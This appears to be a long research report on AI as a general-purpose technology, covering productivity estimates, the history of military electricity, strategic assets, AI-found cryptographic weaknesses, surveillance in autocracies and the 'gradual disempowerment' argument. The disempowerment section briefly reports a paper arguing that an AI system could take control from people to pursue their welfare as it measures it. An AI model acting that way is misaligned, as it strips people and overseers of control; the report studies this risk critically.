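Acemoglu assumed that about 20 per cent of work is exposed, that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of that work within ten years, and that doing so would cut the cost of the automated work by about 14 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives a gain of roughly 0.65 per cent over the decade.

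Because the formula multiplies three uncertain numbers, moderate disagreements about each produce a large disagreement about the result. Making every input 2.2 times as large raises the estimate more than tenfold, from 0.064 to 0.68. Aghion and Bunel reached their higher figure by interpreting the evidence on these inputs more generously, which does not require assuming a radically different kind of AI.

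The second input looks most likely to be out of date because it depends on AI's cost and capabilities, which have both changed a great deal since 2024. The first depends more on the mix of jobs in the economy. On Acemoglu's assumptions, firms would automate less than 5 per cent of work by the mid-2030s. Executives already spend nearly 4 per cent of a 40-hour week using AI. This makes Acemoglu's figure look low, although using a tool is not the same as automating a task and executives are not typical workers.

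Aghion and Bunel's second estimate, of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year, assumes that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technological revolutions. It is less persuasive as a forecast for the next decade because it draws on the years when electricity and information technology were adding most to growth, and Crafts's work shows that such years can come decades after a technology arrives. Applying the estimate to the next decade therefore assumes that firms will get through the slow stages quickly.

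Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent over three years, or a little under 0.5 per cent a year. If output per worker grows 1.5 times as fast as total factor productivity, their forecast corresponds to about 0.3 points of total factor productivity growth a year. That is within Gal and colleagues' range and nearly five times Acemoglu's estimate.

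The task-based estimates all count savings on work that people already do. They leave out new products and the more productive research that Crafts thinks AI may bring, which could matter more than the estimates' inputs. Current surveys of business use would not measure these gains either.

The productivity statistics cannot settle the dispute yet. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported 2.1 per cent growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the December revision raised the figure to 2.4 per cent. That 0.3-point revision is more than four times the annual effect Acemoglu predicts. An effect of 0.68 points should become visible if it lasts several years, although economists would still have to rule out other causes.

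### Whether wide use amounts to dependence

Use by a quarter of businesses is poor evidence that they depend on AI. Most of the uses in these surveys could stop tomorrow without halting the business. A firm that drafts its advertisements with AI could go back to having employees write them, and most firms still use AI only to help people who do the work themselves. The functions whose failure would halt a firm soonest, such as production and sourcing, are among those where AI is least common.

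Dependence could still be severe in particular places, and an average would not show it. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) distinguishes between using AI as a tool and delegating economic decisions and actions to it. A firm that has delegated its purchasing to an AI agent and dismissed its buyers may depend on AI more than one where every employee uses a chatbot. The paper notes that comparable worldwide data do not yet exist on how many tasks firms delegate or on how people override the systems.

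Researchers could get some of the missing evidence from outages. When a major AI service fails, they could compare deliveries, payments and customer complaints at firms that use it with those at similar firms that do not. If the affected firms only worked more slowly for a day, they were not very dependent. Longer outages would show whether other suppliers could take on the work.

Hiring is another sign to watch, because firms that recruit fewer beginners may eventually lose the skill to work without AI, like the hospital that stopped teaching triage. The decline in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI may be an early stage of this loss, though it could reverse when hiring recovers.

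The Census Bureau already asks firms which of 15 business functions use AI. It could collect more direct evidence by also asking how long each function would keep running if AI were unavailable.

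## Reaching military power and national security

A technology can change a country's security quickly, through one weapon, or slowly, through many improvements to its armed forces and the industries that supply them. Nuclear weapons, the standard example of a narrow transformation, took only a few years to change how governments judged the harm a great-power war would do. Electricity spread to almost every part of armies and navies over decades.

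Ding and Dafoe call the slow process a general-purpose military transformation. They think research on military innovation has concentrated too much on particular weapons. For example, one review of 60 cases, drawn from 73 books and articles, did not mention electricity. They expect a general-purpose military transformation to work through many military uses and to increase what a country's factories can produce for war. They also expect its largest effects to come late and to favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the same technology.

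### Electricity in war

To test these expectations, Ding and Dafoe studied engineering journals, the writings of the American naval officer and inventor B. A. Fiske, and later histories. By the late nineteenth century, armed forces were using electricity for searchlights, telegraphs and firing guns. Each use was a fairly modest improvement, but together they gave armed forces new capabilities. The dreadnought, the leading battleship of the early twentieth century, relied on electrical rangefinders and communications to direct all its heavy guns as one system.

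Many people had expected something more dramatic. A 1911 magazine described a future in which waves of electricity would destroy everything for hundreds of miles. But even Fiske, who saw the value of electricity earlier than most, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use.

Radio illustrates the delay. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, and the Royal Navy had a patchy global network by 1914. Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938, 50 years after Hertz's demonstration. Aeroplanes did not exist for the first 15 of those years, so the late date partly reflects the history of flight.

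Organisational problems caused some of the delay. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, because senior officers feared that orders from shore would weaken their authority at sea. Armed forces also needed people who could maintain the equipment. In 1942 Britain created a corps of electrical and mechanical engineers, which had 158,000 members by May 1945.

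Electricity also helped countries produce more weapons. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes at the start of the First World War and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity for such increases, but they do not separate its effect from the effect of wartime spending, which would have raised production anyway.

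Some uses of electricity mattered much sooner. The French used searchlights during the Prussian siege of Paris in 1870, and other countries quickly copied them. In the First World War, British radio intelligence broke German ciphers and tracked submarines. British codebreakers also read the Zimmermann telegram, a secret German message whose exposure helped bring the United States into the war. A general-purpose technology can therefore spread slowly overall and still have sudden effects in one area.

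### Why Britain gained more than Russia

Russia was an early innovator in military electricity. It jammed Japanese radio signals in 1904, and Japan sent a delegation to study its electric mines. But it had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders because the Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt them. The Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

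Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the gap in electrical communications without any special role for the electrical industry. Ding and Dafoe therefore compare the two countries' submarines, which had few uses and did not depend on a broad base of skills. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some as good as any abroad, and was much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrical communications.

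The comparison only weakly supports the theory. Building 18 submarines takes far less work than equipping an army of millions, so the difference may reflect cost more than generality. Russian submarines also used German engines, so they still depended on the electrical industry.

Other scholars expect general-purpose technologies to narrow military gaps. Daniel Drezner argues that these technologies spread quickly to countries that are behind, because private firms develop them and the fixed costs are low. Michael Horowitz thinks this could happen with AI if military systems stay close to civilian ones. The disagreement is largely about what counts as having the technology. For example, although any army could buy a dynamo, few could train thousands of electricians and redesign their communications.

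### What the electricity case suggests about AI

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from advances in deep learning in the early 2010s. They estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its most important military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that countries may now adopt technologies faster. As with the economic delays, the estimate depends heavily on the starting date chosen.

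Ding and Dafoe think people pay too much attention to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Such weapons may matter a good deal, but Ding and Dafoe expect larger effects from the combined use of AI in communications, intelligence, logistics and cyber operations, and from more productive factories. The history of electricity supports some caution about spectacular weapons, but it is a poor reason to dismiss autonomous ones. Electric death rays never worked, whereas countries can already build weapons with some autonomy.

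Ding and Dafoe also predict that a large pool of ordinary AI engineers will help armed forces more than a few star researchers will, because someone has to adapt general systems to thousands of particular jobs. AI that writes software may weaken this prediction by doing part of the adapting. It would help less with other causes of delay, such as officers who do not want to give up authority.

### Strategic general-purpose technologies

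Governments rarely control a general-purpose technology from start to finish, because most of its uses are commercial. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, studies the politics that result. Because a strategic general-purpose technology matters greatly to both the economy and national security, it is of central political interest to three actors:

- The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's risks. It can fund research and make laws.
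- Firms want profit. They are good at turning research into products, but laws and public opinion constrain them.
- Researchers want to pursue research, usually openly. They have expertise, but depend on other people's money.

Leung divides a technology's life cycle into three phases. During "emergence and promise", the state pays for most research because the commercial value is too uncertain for private investors. During "commercialisation and proliferation", firms take over much of the funding, costs fall, and the technology spreads abroad. Governments start to want it for their armed forces and worry about who else has it. During "consolidation and contestation", a few firms dominate the market and their conflicts with the state grow. A sudden failure or misuse often starts this last phase by alarming the public and prompting regulation.

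Leung rated seven candidate technologies and chose three as American case studies.

| Technology | Economic value | Security relevance | Generality | Case study: start of each phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | High | High | Moderate | 1957, 1992, 2001 |
| Biotechnology | High | High | High | 1953, 1980, 2001 |
| Cryptography | High | High | High | 1970, 1981, 1991 |
| Nanotechnology | Unclear | Unclear | High | – |
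| Lasers | Moderate | Low | Moderate | – |
| Microprocessors | High | Low | High | – |
| Nuclear technology | High | High | Low | – |

The first phase lasted about a decade for cryptography and 35 years for aerospace, so the model is better at predicting the order of events than their timing. Leung dates AI's first phase from 1956 to 2012 and, in 2019, placed AI in the second phase. Leung predicted that the state would gain control over AI, especially through export controls, and that researchers would lose influence. Leung also expected some firms to refuse military work on ethical grounds and others to sell to the armed forces with little resistance.

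All three cases come from the United States at a time when it led the world in many technologies. A country that imports its AI would face a different problem, because the firms it wanted to influence would mostly be subject to another government's laws.

### A test for strategic assets

Officials often call a technology strategic when they mean only that it is important. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a stricter test:

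strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is here a spillover that firms or branches of the armed forces neglect. Nationalisation here means the extent to which the externality affects one country and not its rivals. It does not refer to public ownership.

The factors multiply, so an asset needs all three to be strategic. An asset that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would have a strategic level of only 0.08, although its average score would be 0.63. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they score low on externality. Basic medical research has large externalities, but rivals benefit from it too.

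Three kinds of externality can make an asset strategic, illustrated by aircraft engines, railways and nitrates. High costs and the need for long experience keep newcomers out of aircraft engine manufacturing, so firms invest too little without government support. Railways brought benefits throughout the economy that their builders could not capture. Germany needed nitrates for explosives in the First World War, but they came mostly from Chile, and a British blockade could cut them off.

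Lists based on importance alone can miss that last kind. In 1988 Avtex, an American clothing-fibre company, announced it was closing. It turned out to be the only producer of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets, and approving a replacement would have taken longer than the remaining supply would last. The government and the aerospace industry had to negotiate a deal to keep it open.

Ding and Dafoe find all three kinds of externality in computer chips. The table extends their reasoning to the advanced chips that run AI and to a chatbot that people use for everyday questions. Its verdicts are inferences from the test.

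| | Advanced AI chips | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | High, for both industry and weapons | Moderate, since most of its tasks have substitutes |
| Externality | High: few producers, high barriers to entry and wide benefits | Fairly low, though data from users may entrench the leading firms |
| Nationalisation | High, because a government can deny chips to a rival | Low, because other countries can offer similar products |
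| Strategic level | High | Low |

Leung nevertheless rated microprocessors low for security relevance. The American government has acted as though Ding and Dafoe were right, restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

The low score applies only to the chatbot as a product. The model behind it might also be able to find flaws in an enemy's software, and that ability could score very high. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that the test gives different results for a product, a technique and a whole industry, so anyone applying it to "AI" has to say which they mean.

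Even after a clear verdict, a government still has to decide what to do. Ding and Dafoe point out that American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking machines. Refusing to sell these machines to China would exploit its dependence, but it could also weaken the lead the policy was meant to protect. American firms would lose revenue that pays for research, and European and Japanese competitors could take the sales.

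### Armed forces and AI developers

Military use of AI predates today's chatbots. Leung describes a team that the US Defense Department set up in 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning, and reports that China's armed forces had already used AI in unmanned aircraft and submarines. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These projects show that armed forces want AI, but spending and prototypes are weak evidence of how much better they fight with it.

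Developers now make some decisions that affect national security before any government does. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level on its scale of cybersecurity risk. The company planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. As Leung's model predicts, the ability to innovate has moved from the state to firms. The state's control over firms is harder to judge, because some of it is cooperation that firms could in principle refuse.

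### The weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check who sent them. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, such as finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to give a known product. A large quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so the American standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" methods that rely on different problems.

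AI began contributing to codebreaking research before it threatened any system in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum standard, and the other worked on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. The work on HAWK took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

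More seriously, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms, but said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

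The seriousness of a weakness depends on how much it reduces the number of guesses an attacker needs. Suppose an attacker's computers can make 10¹⁸ guesses a second. Breaking a system that requires 2¹²⁸ guesses would take about 11 trillion years. A discovery that cut the number to 2¹⁰⁰ would be a major mathematical advance, but the attack would still take 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ guesses it would take two weeks. Outsiders cannot tell how large a reduction the new findings allow, but the companies moved the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they take the findings seriously.

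The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects America's most sensitive networks, had already urged their operators to speed up the change. The agency warned, in a text reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that these networks, critical infrastructure and nearly all other modern technology depend on cryptography. A single mathematical discovery can therefore affect banks, power companies and armies at once, even if they share no supplier. Testing suppliers one at a time, as EU financial supervisors do, could easily miss this dependence.

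The NSA also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later. Waiting for a practical attack before changing the cryptography would therefore be too late for secrets that must last. Suppose a message has to stay secret for ten years, and an attack becomes practical in eight. Someone who records the message today can read it two years too soon. If the network takes five years to change its cryptography, a message sent just before the change can be read seven years too soon.

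Replacing cryptography is slow. Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) describes a plan that allowed 13 years for full implementation. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the NSA has said new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system. Some operators already faced a deadline of 1 January under newer rules. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, says the real measure of readiness is agility, the ability to swap one algorithm for another, rather than faith in any particular algorithm.

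### Gradual or sudden change

The cryptography findings complicate the pattern of slow change. Electric motors were of limited use until factories were rebuilt around them, but a small team with a working attack on a cipher could use it on existing computers. Slow institutions delay most benefits of a new technology, but they make this kind of harm worse because defenders need years to replace a cipher that an attacker can break quickly.

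Other cyberattacks could move fast for the same reason. In June 2026 a body representing the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about the risks of frontier AI, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). More than 100 companies gave a similar warning in August and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). These are forecasts, and some of the companies sell products that would help with defence, but intelligence agencies and competing firms largely agree.

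None of this refutes Ding and Dafoe's main claim, which concerns the largest effects on military power as a whole. A technology can have a fast effect in one area while change elsewhere is slow, as when British codebreakers suddenly affected the First World War while most military uses of electricity were still immature. It would cast serious doubt on the claim if AI greatly improved intelligence, logistics, weapons and military production together well before the 2050s, but the evidence so far does not show that.

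Cyber capability undermines any conclusion from the theory that governments have decades to prepare. A better guide to how long they have is how much an AI system needs from the physical world. It can search for flaws in software or mathematics wherever there are enough computers, and the results can spread in seconds. A navy that wants autonomous ships has to design and build them and train crews to work with them, and replacing a fleet takes many years.

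A technology that reaches military use quickly does not necessarily give a lasting advantage. On Ding and Dafoe's test, an undisclosed way to break a common cipher would be highly strategic, because one country could read its rivals' messages while its own remained safe. Most of that value would disappear once everyone changed to a stronger cipher, though the country could still read messages it had recorded earlier. A bomber or a satellite network, by contrast, does not lose its value just because a rival learns that it exists.

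The timing may help defenders. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because organisations were already moving to new standards and could discover the weak ones first. This depends on some hard problems withstanding the attacks, and on defenders replacing the old cryptography before someone else finds the same weaknesses. Two companies have already found weaknesses independently within months.

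## Reaching government and political power

A technology can reach government in three ways. Officials can use it as a tool for work they already do. It can make or shape decisions that bind people, such as who receives a benefit. It can also change what rulers need from the people they rule, such as taxes and military service.

### Tools, decisions and what rulers need

Punched cards entered government as a tool for counting the census. American clerks took most of a decade to tabulate the 1880 census. For the 1890 census they punched a card for each of about 63 million people, and Herman Hollerith's electric machines did the counting. Officials still decided what to ask and what to do with the answers, but machine counting encouraged governments to take on work that clerks could hardly have done by hand. In the 1930s the new Social Security programme used punched-card machines to keep earnings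 records for some 26 million workers. By then the government depended on such machines, although it could later replace the cards with computers.

An automated system does not need to be sophisticated to do great harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme used automation to make binding decisions, and its software only did simple arithmetic. From 2015 the government compared people's benefit records with their annual tax records, and the software spread each person's income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half, the software treated the income as A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year. The person then seemed to have earned too much while on benefits and to owe money back. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some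 433,000 people.

Oil drilling made some rulers less dependent on their people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the historian Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. A government that needed a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights, and one that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools. A government funded by oil relies less on its citizens' taxes and can keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing the revenue with them.

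The printing press is harder to classify because it gave rulers a new reason to win over readers but didn't change their need for taxes and soldiers. It made criticism of rulers cheaper to spread, and they responded by censoring printers and publishing their own side of the argument.

AI could enter government in all three ways. It could be a tool that summarises tax files, or it could make binding decisions about who must pay a penalty. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would need less from everyone else.

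### Why cheaper surveillance might make repression last

Close surveillance used to take many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff, and even more informants, in a country of 16 million. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance on this scale. If it takes ten officers to watch one person around the clock, a force of 10,000 can watch 1,000 people. If software flags unusual behaviour and one officer can check the alerts for 100 people, the same force can watch a million.

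This could make repression last longer because police could find organisers before a protest grows, and other people might keep quiet if they thought the government was watching. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, found evidence of such self-censorship in a survey experiment in Kazakhstan. According to *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, the experiment surveyed 5,025 people in November 2023. But survey answers are only indirect evidence of whether people would join a protest.

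Automation could also remove a human check on rulers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. If automation lets a ruler rely on fewer people, their refusal becomes less of a threat.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think surveillance may permanently strengthen authoritarian governments, but that this depends more on political factors than technological ones. In their view, a government with enough money can already carry out widespread surveillance. If so, technology alone cannot explain why some governments use surveillance for repression and others do not. Differences in courts, elections and press freedom are more likely explanations.

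But surveillance can weaken the journalists and opposition parties who would otherwise limit it. Politics may therefore determine whether a government builds such a system, yet have less influence once it is in place.

### Evidence on AI and autocracy

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether Chinese local governments buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it helps curb unrest. They combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. Local police and other security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest, with purchases about 0.2 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in unrest. The estimate was 0.35 to 0.38 when they used only the variation in unrest that local weather helped to predict.

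Testing whether the technology reduced unrest was harder, because places with more unrest also buy more of it. The researchers therefore looked at times when the weather made unrest more likely. An increase of one standard deviation in a place's stock of security AI cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half, while cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by public bodies outside security, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result reflects better-run local governments.

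The evidence that AI suppresses unrest is fairly weak. The main estimate narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance in the simplest version of the analysis, though it passes in some others. Unlike the weather, AI purchases were a choice, so places that bought more may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

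They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This fits the concern that rulers will need fewer people to enforce their orders. Governments can also tighten their control over the people they keep. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang, whose team used 51,611 Chinese procurement contracts to study how cities monitor their own street-level workers. These workers carry phones that track their location, and they must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that adopted this monitoring had a statistically significant fall in protests. By making it harder for officials to avoid unpleasant duties, a government can therefore weaken the human check on its power without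 replacing anyone.

Yet people in China still protest. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* recorded 5,343 acts of dissent in 2025, 44 per cent more than in 2024. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) argues that surveillance makes organising harder but does not remove grievances such as unpaid wages and seized land. But protests can increase even when surveillance works. If grievances would have doubled the number of protests and surveillance prevented a quarter of them, the number would still rise by 50 per cent.

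Recent figures are even harder to interpret because a drop in recorded protests may mean that the government hid them rather than prevented them. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) counted 846 events in the second quarter of 2026, 45 per cent fewer than a year earlier, but attributes much of the drop to heavier censorship.

Different kinds of surveillance may also have different effects. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* distinguishes visible cameras, which encourage people to restrain themselves, from facial recognition, which lets police identify organisers before a protest grows. This distinction could explain why *AI-tocracy* found that cameras alone made no difference.

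The technology is spreading abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by Chinese exporters and 215 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. The study found no such decline in the electoral institutions of mature democracies that imported Chinese systems. This supports Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's emphasis on politics, although governments that were already becoming more repressive might have bought the technology for that reason.

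Carrozza and colleagues think AI helps aspiring autocrats more than established ones, because the aspiring ones can buy a package of tools that China took decades to build. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* reports that at least 11 African governments have spent more than $2 billion on smart-city surveillance that uses AI. Once a government has connected such a network to its national identity database, a successor may find the network hard to remove. But most of these systems are too new for anyone to know whether they make repression last. Comparing similar governments with and without these systems through an economic crisis or a disputed succession would provide better evidence.

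### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Surveillance is one part of a broader argument that governments could stop needing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
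2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
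6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

People matter to the economy as both workers and customers. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages and, without new forms of redistribution, much of their power as customers. They might still be richer than today but have less say over what the economy produces.

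The state's need for taxes works in a similar way. Suppose a government collects 100 in revenue, of which 80 comes from taxes on people's work and spending. A general strike that halves those taxes costs it 40. If AI companies later pay 90 of the 100 and people pay the other 10, the same strike costs it only 5. People would still have the right to strike and vote, but a government that ignored them would lose much less revenue.

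Competition encourages each step. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose customers to one that does not, and a state that relies on human soldiers and officials may fear falling behind its rivals. People can make these choices without wanting the overall result.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system could take control away from people even without competition, because doing so was the best way to pursue their welfare as the system measured it. If that is right, an international agreement to limit competition would not remove the danger.

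### Objections and replies

One objection is that economies, states and cultures can correct one another, as when governments regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence can also run the other way. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who lose their wages, they regain an income but come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. These are good reasons not to rely on checks and balances, but they do not show that checks and balances would fail, and governments did eventually restrict tobacco.

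Critics can also ask why people would not notice the process and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies and states would use their growing influence to resist such attempts. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that people may not recognise a loss of cultural influence, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. This could happen, but the claim is hard to test. If people say they are content, a supporter can always answer that AI has changed what they want. A more useful test would look for changes that people object to once they learn how those changes came about.

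*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. This assumption matters because people keep some bargaining power as long as the economy or the state needs them for something. If AI could do every job except repairing power lines, line workers could still bring a government to a halt. But the government could pay those few workers well and ignore everyone else.

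People might instead keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that English landowners started from a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. However, the landowners lost it slowly, and the House of Lords could still veto most legislation until 1911. Ownership and legal rights might therefore at least delay people's loss of influence.

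The comparison with oil states is the argument's best historical evidence, but the evidence is mixed. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to provide extensive public services. Those two countries better illustrate how people can be comfortable but have little political power. Norway discovered large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large increase in revenue. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so it does not show what would happen in a state that needed neither.

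Some of this process might begin with ordinary use of chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, describes how work by teams of people and AI might reflect human values less well than work by people alone, yet outcompete it by being cheaper or better in other ways. The study distinguishes this from the more permanent and widespread loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

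### AI in public offices, courts and lawmaking

Governments are using AI more, but their records of that use are poor. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that AI uses at 11 federal agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses from 32 to 282. In Britain, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 entries in the government's register of algorithms in January 2025. The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in the Dutch central government in 2024, and only 5 per cent appeared in the public register. In these totals, a translation tool and a system that selects people for fraud investigations also each count as one use.

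Some AI failures in courts have been easy to correct. In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors and later explained that their staff had used AI to help draft them. The judges could issue new orders because they and their staff still knew how to do the work. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help draft and review legislation. The system could remain a tool if legislators understood and debated each proposal, but it would shape binding decisions if they routinely accepted what it produced.

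Governments have also abandoned AI systems. Amsterdam built one to select welfare applications for investigation and tried to remove its bias against particular groups. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the system showed new biases in a live trial, and the city dropped it. Caseworkers continued to assess applications without it. In January 2025, The Guardian reported that Britain's welfare department had dropped at least six AI prototypes.

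These withdrawals are evidence that the changes were still reversible, but they were easy cases. Nobody relied on the prototypes, and Amsterdam still had its caseworkers. Australia used Robodebt for years, but ending it stopped the pursuit of supposed debts without interrupting anyone's benefits. It would be much more informative to see a government withdraw a system that had replaced most of the staff who paid pensions or collected taxes.

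### Signs that a government could no longer do without AI

An outage would show how far officials depended on AI as a tool, as it would in a hospital or a firm. For binding decisions, appeals would provide better evidence. An official who can explain a decision and overturn it is still exercising judgement. If the official can only run the same system again, people who appeal have little chance of getting an error corrected. Investigators could test whether officials catch errors by adding known mistakes to some practice cases and counting how many the officials found.

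A legislature can also create dependence by passing a law that only machines can apply cheaply. Suppose a new benefit changes every week with each household's income and energy use. Recalculating it by hand for 10 million households, at ten minutes each, would take about 42,000 full-time clerks. The benefit would depend on software from its first day, even though no existing staff had lost their skills. Legislators could still end this dependence by simplifying the law. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a sign of how well people can understand it. Another reason to track it is that complexity can make a law dependent on software.

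It is harder to observe whether rulers still need their people. Researchers could compare how governments respond to strikes, protests and lost elections as a growing share of government revenue comes from AI companies. A government that ignored one strike might have expected it to end soon. If governments in many countries repeatedly ignored such pressure, that would be stronger evidence that they no longer needed their people, especially if they had given way to similar pressure before.

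People could depend on AI without having lost power. A country could rely on AI to pay pensions, for example, while its voters still decided who received them and how much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence from disempowerment, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost any realistic means of restoring their influence. The clearest warning would be if a government elected to remove an AI system had the money and legal power to do it, but gave up because the state could not function without the system.

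## How the criteria have been applied to AI

Most tests of whether AI is a general-purpose technology measure how far it has spread and reveal little about whether anyone depends on it. The older tests also cover a different kind of AI, because before about 2022 researchers mostly studied systems that did one job each, such as recognising faces or recommending products.

### Patents, job postings and exposed tasks

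The number of AI patents depends heavily on the definition of AI. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) uses four methods to identify AI patents among those the United States granted between 1990 and 2019.

| Method | AI patents found |
|---|---|
| Searching the text for AI terms | 67,187 |
| Following citations to AI research | 178,004 |
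| Rules from the World Intellectual Property Organization | 158,652 |
| Machine learning, used by the US patent office | 595,047 |

Together the four methods found 735,565 patents, but only about 10,000 of these (1.36 per cent) appeared in the results of all four. By the end of the period, AI patenting was accelerating according to two methods and slowing according to the other two.

Even so, all four sets of patents had the features of a general-purpose technology. Patenting grew, inventors in many other fields cited the patents, and the patents spanned many technological classes. The set found by text search was the smallest but showed the strongest growth and generality. Hötte and colleagues did not try to judge which set captured AI best, and it would be circular to choose the text search because it made AI look general and then cite it as evidence that AI is general. The agreement between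 the four sets is better evidence. However, other candidate general-purpose technologies showed similar trends, so the test distinguishes AI patents from the average patent but not from patents in those technologies.

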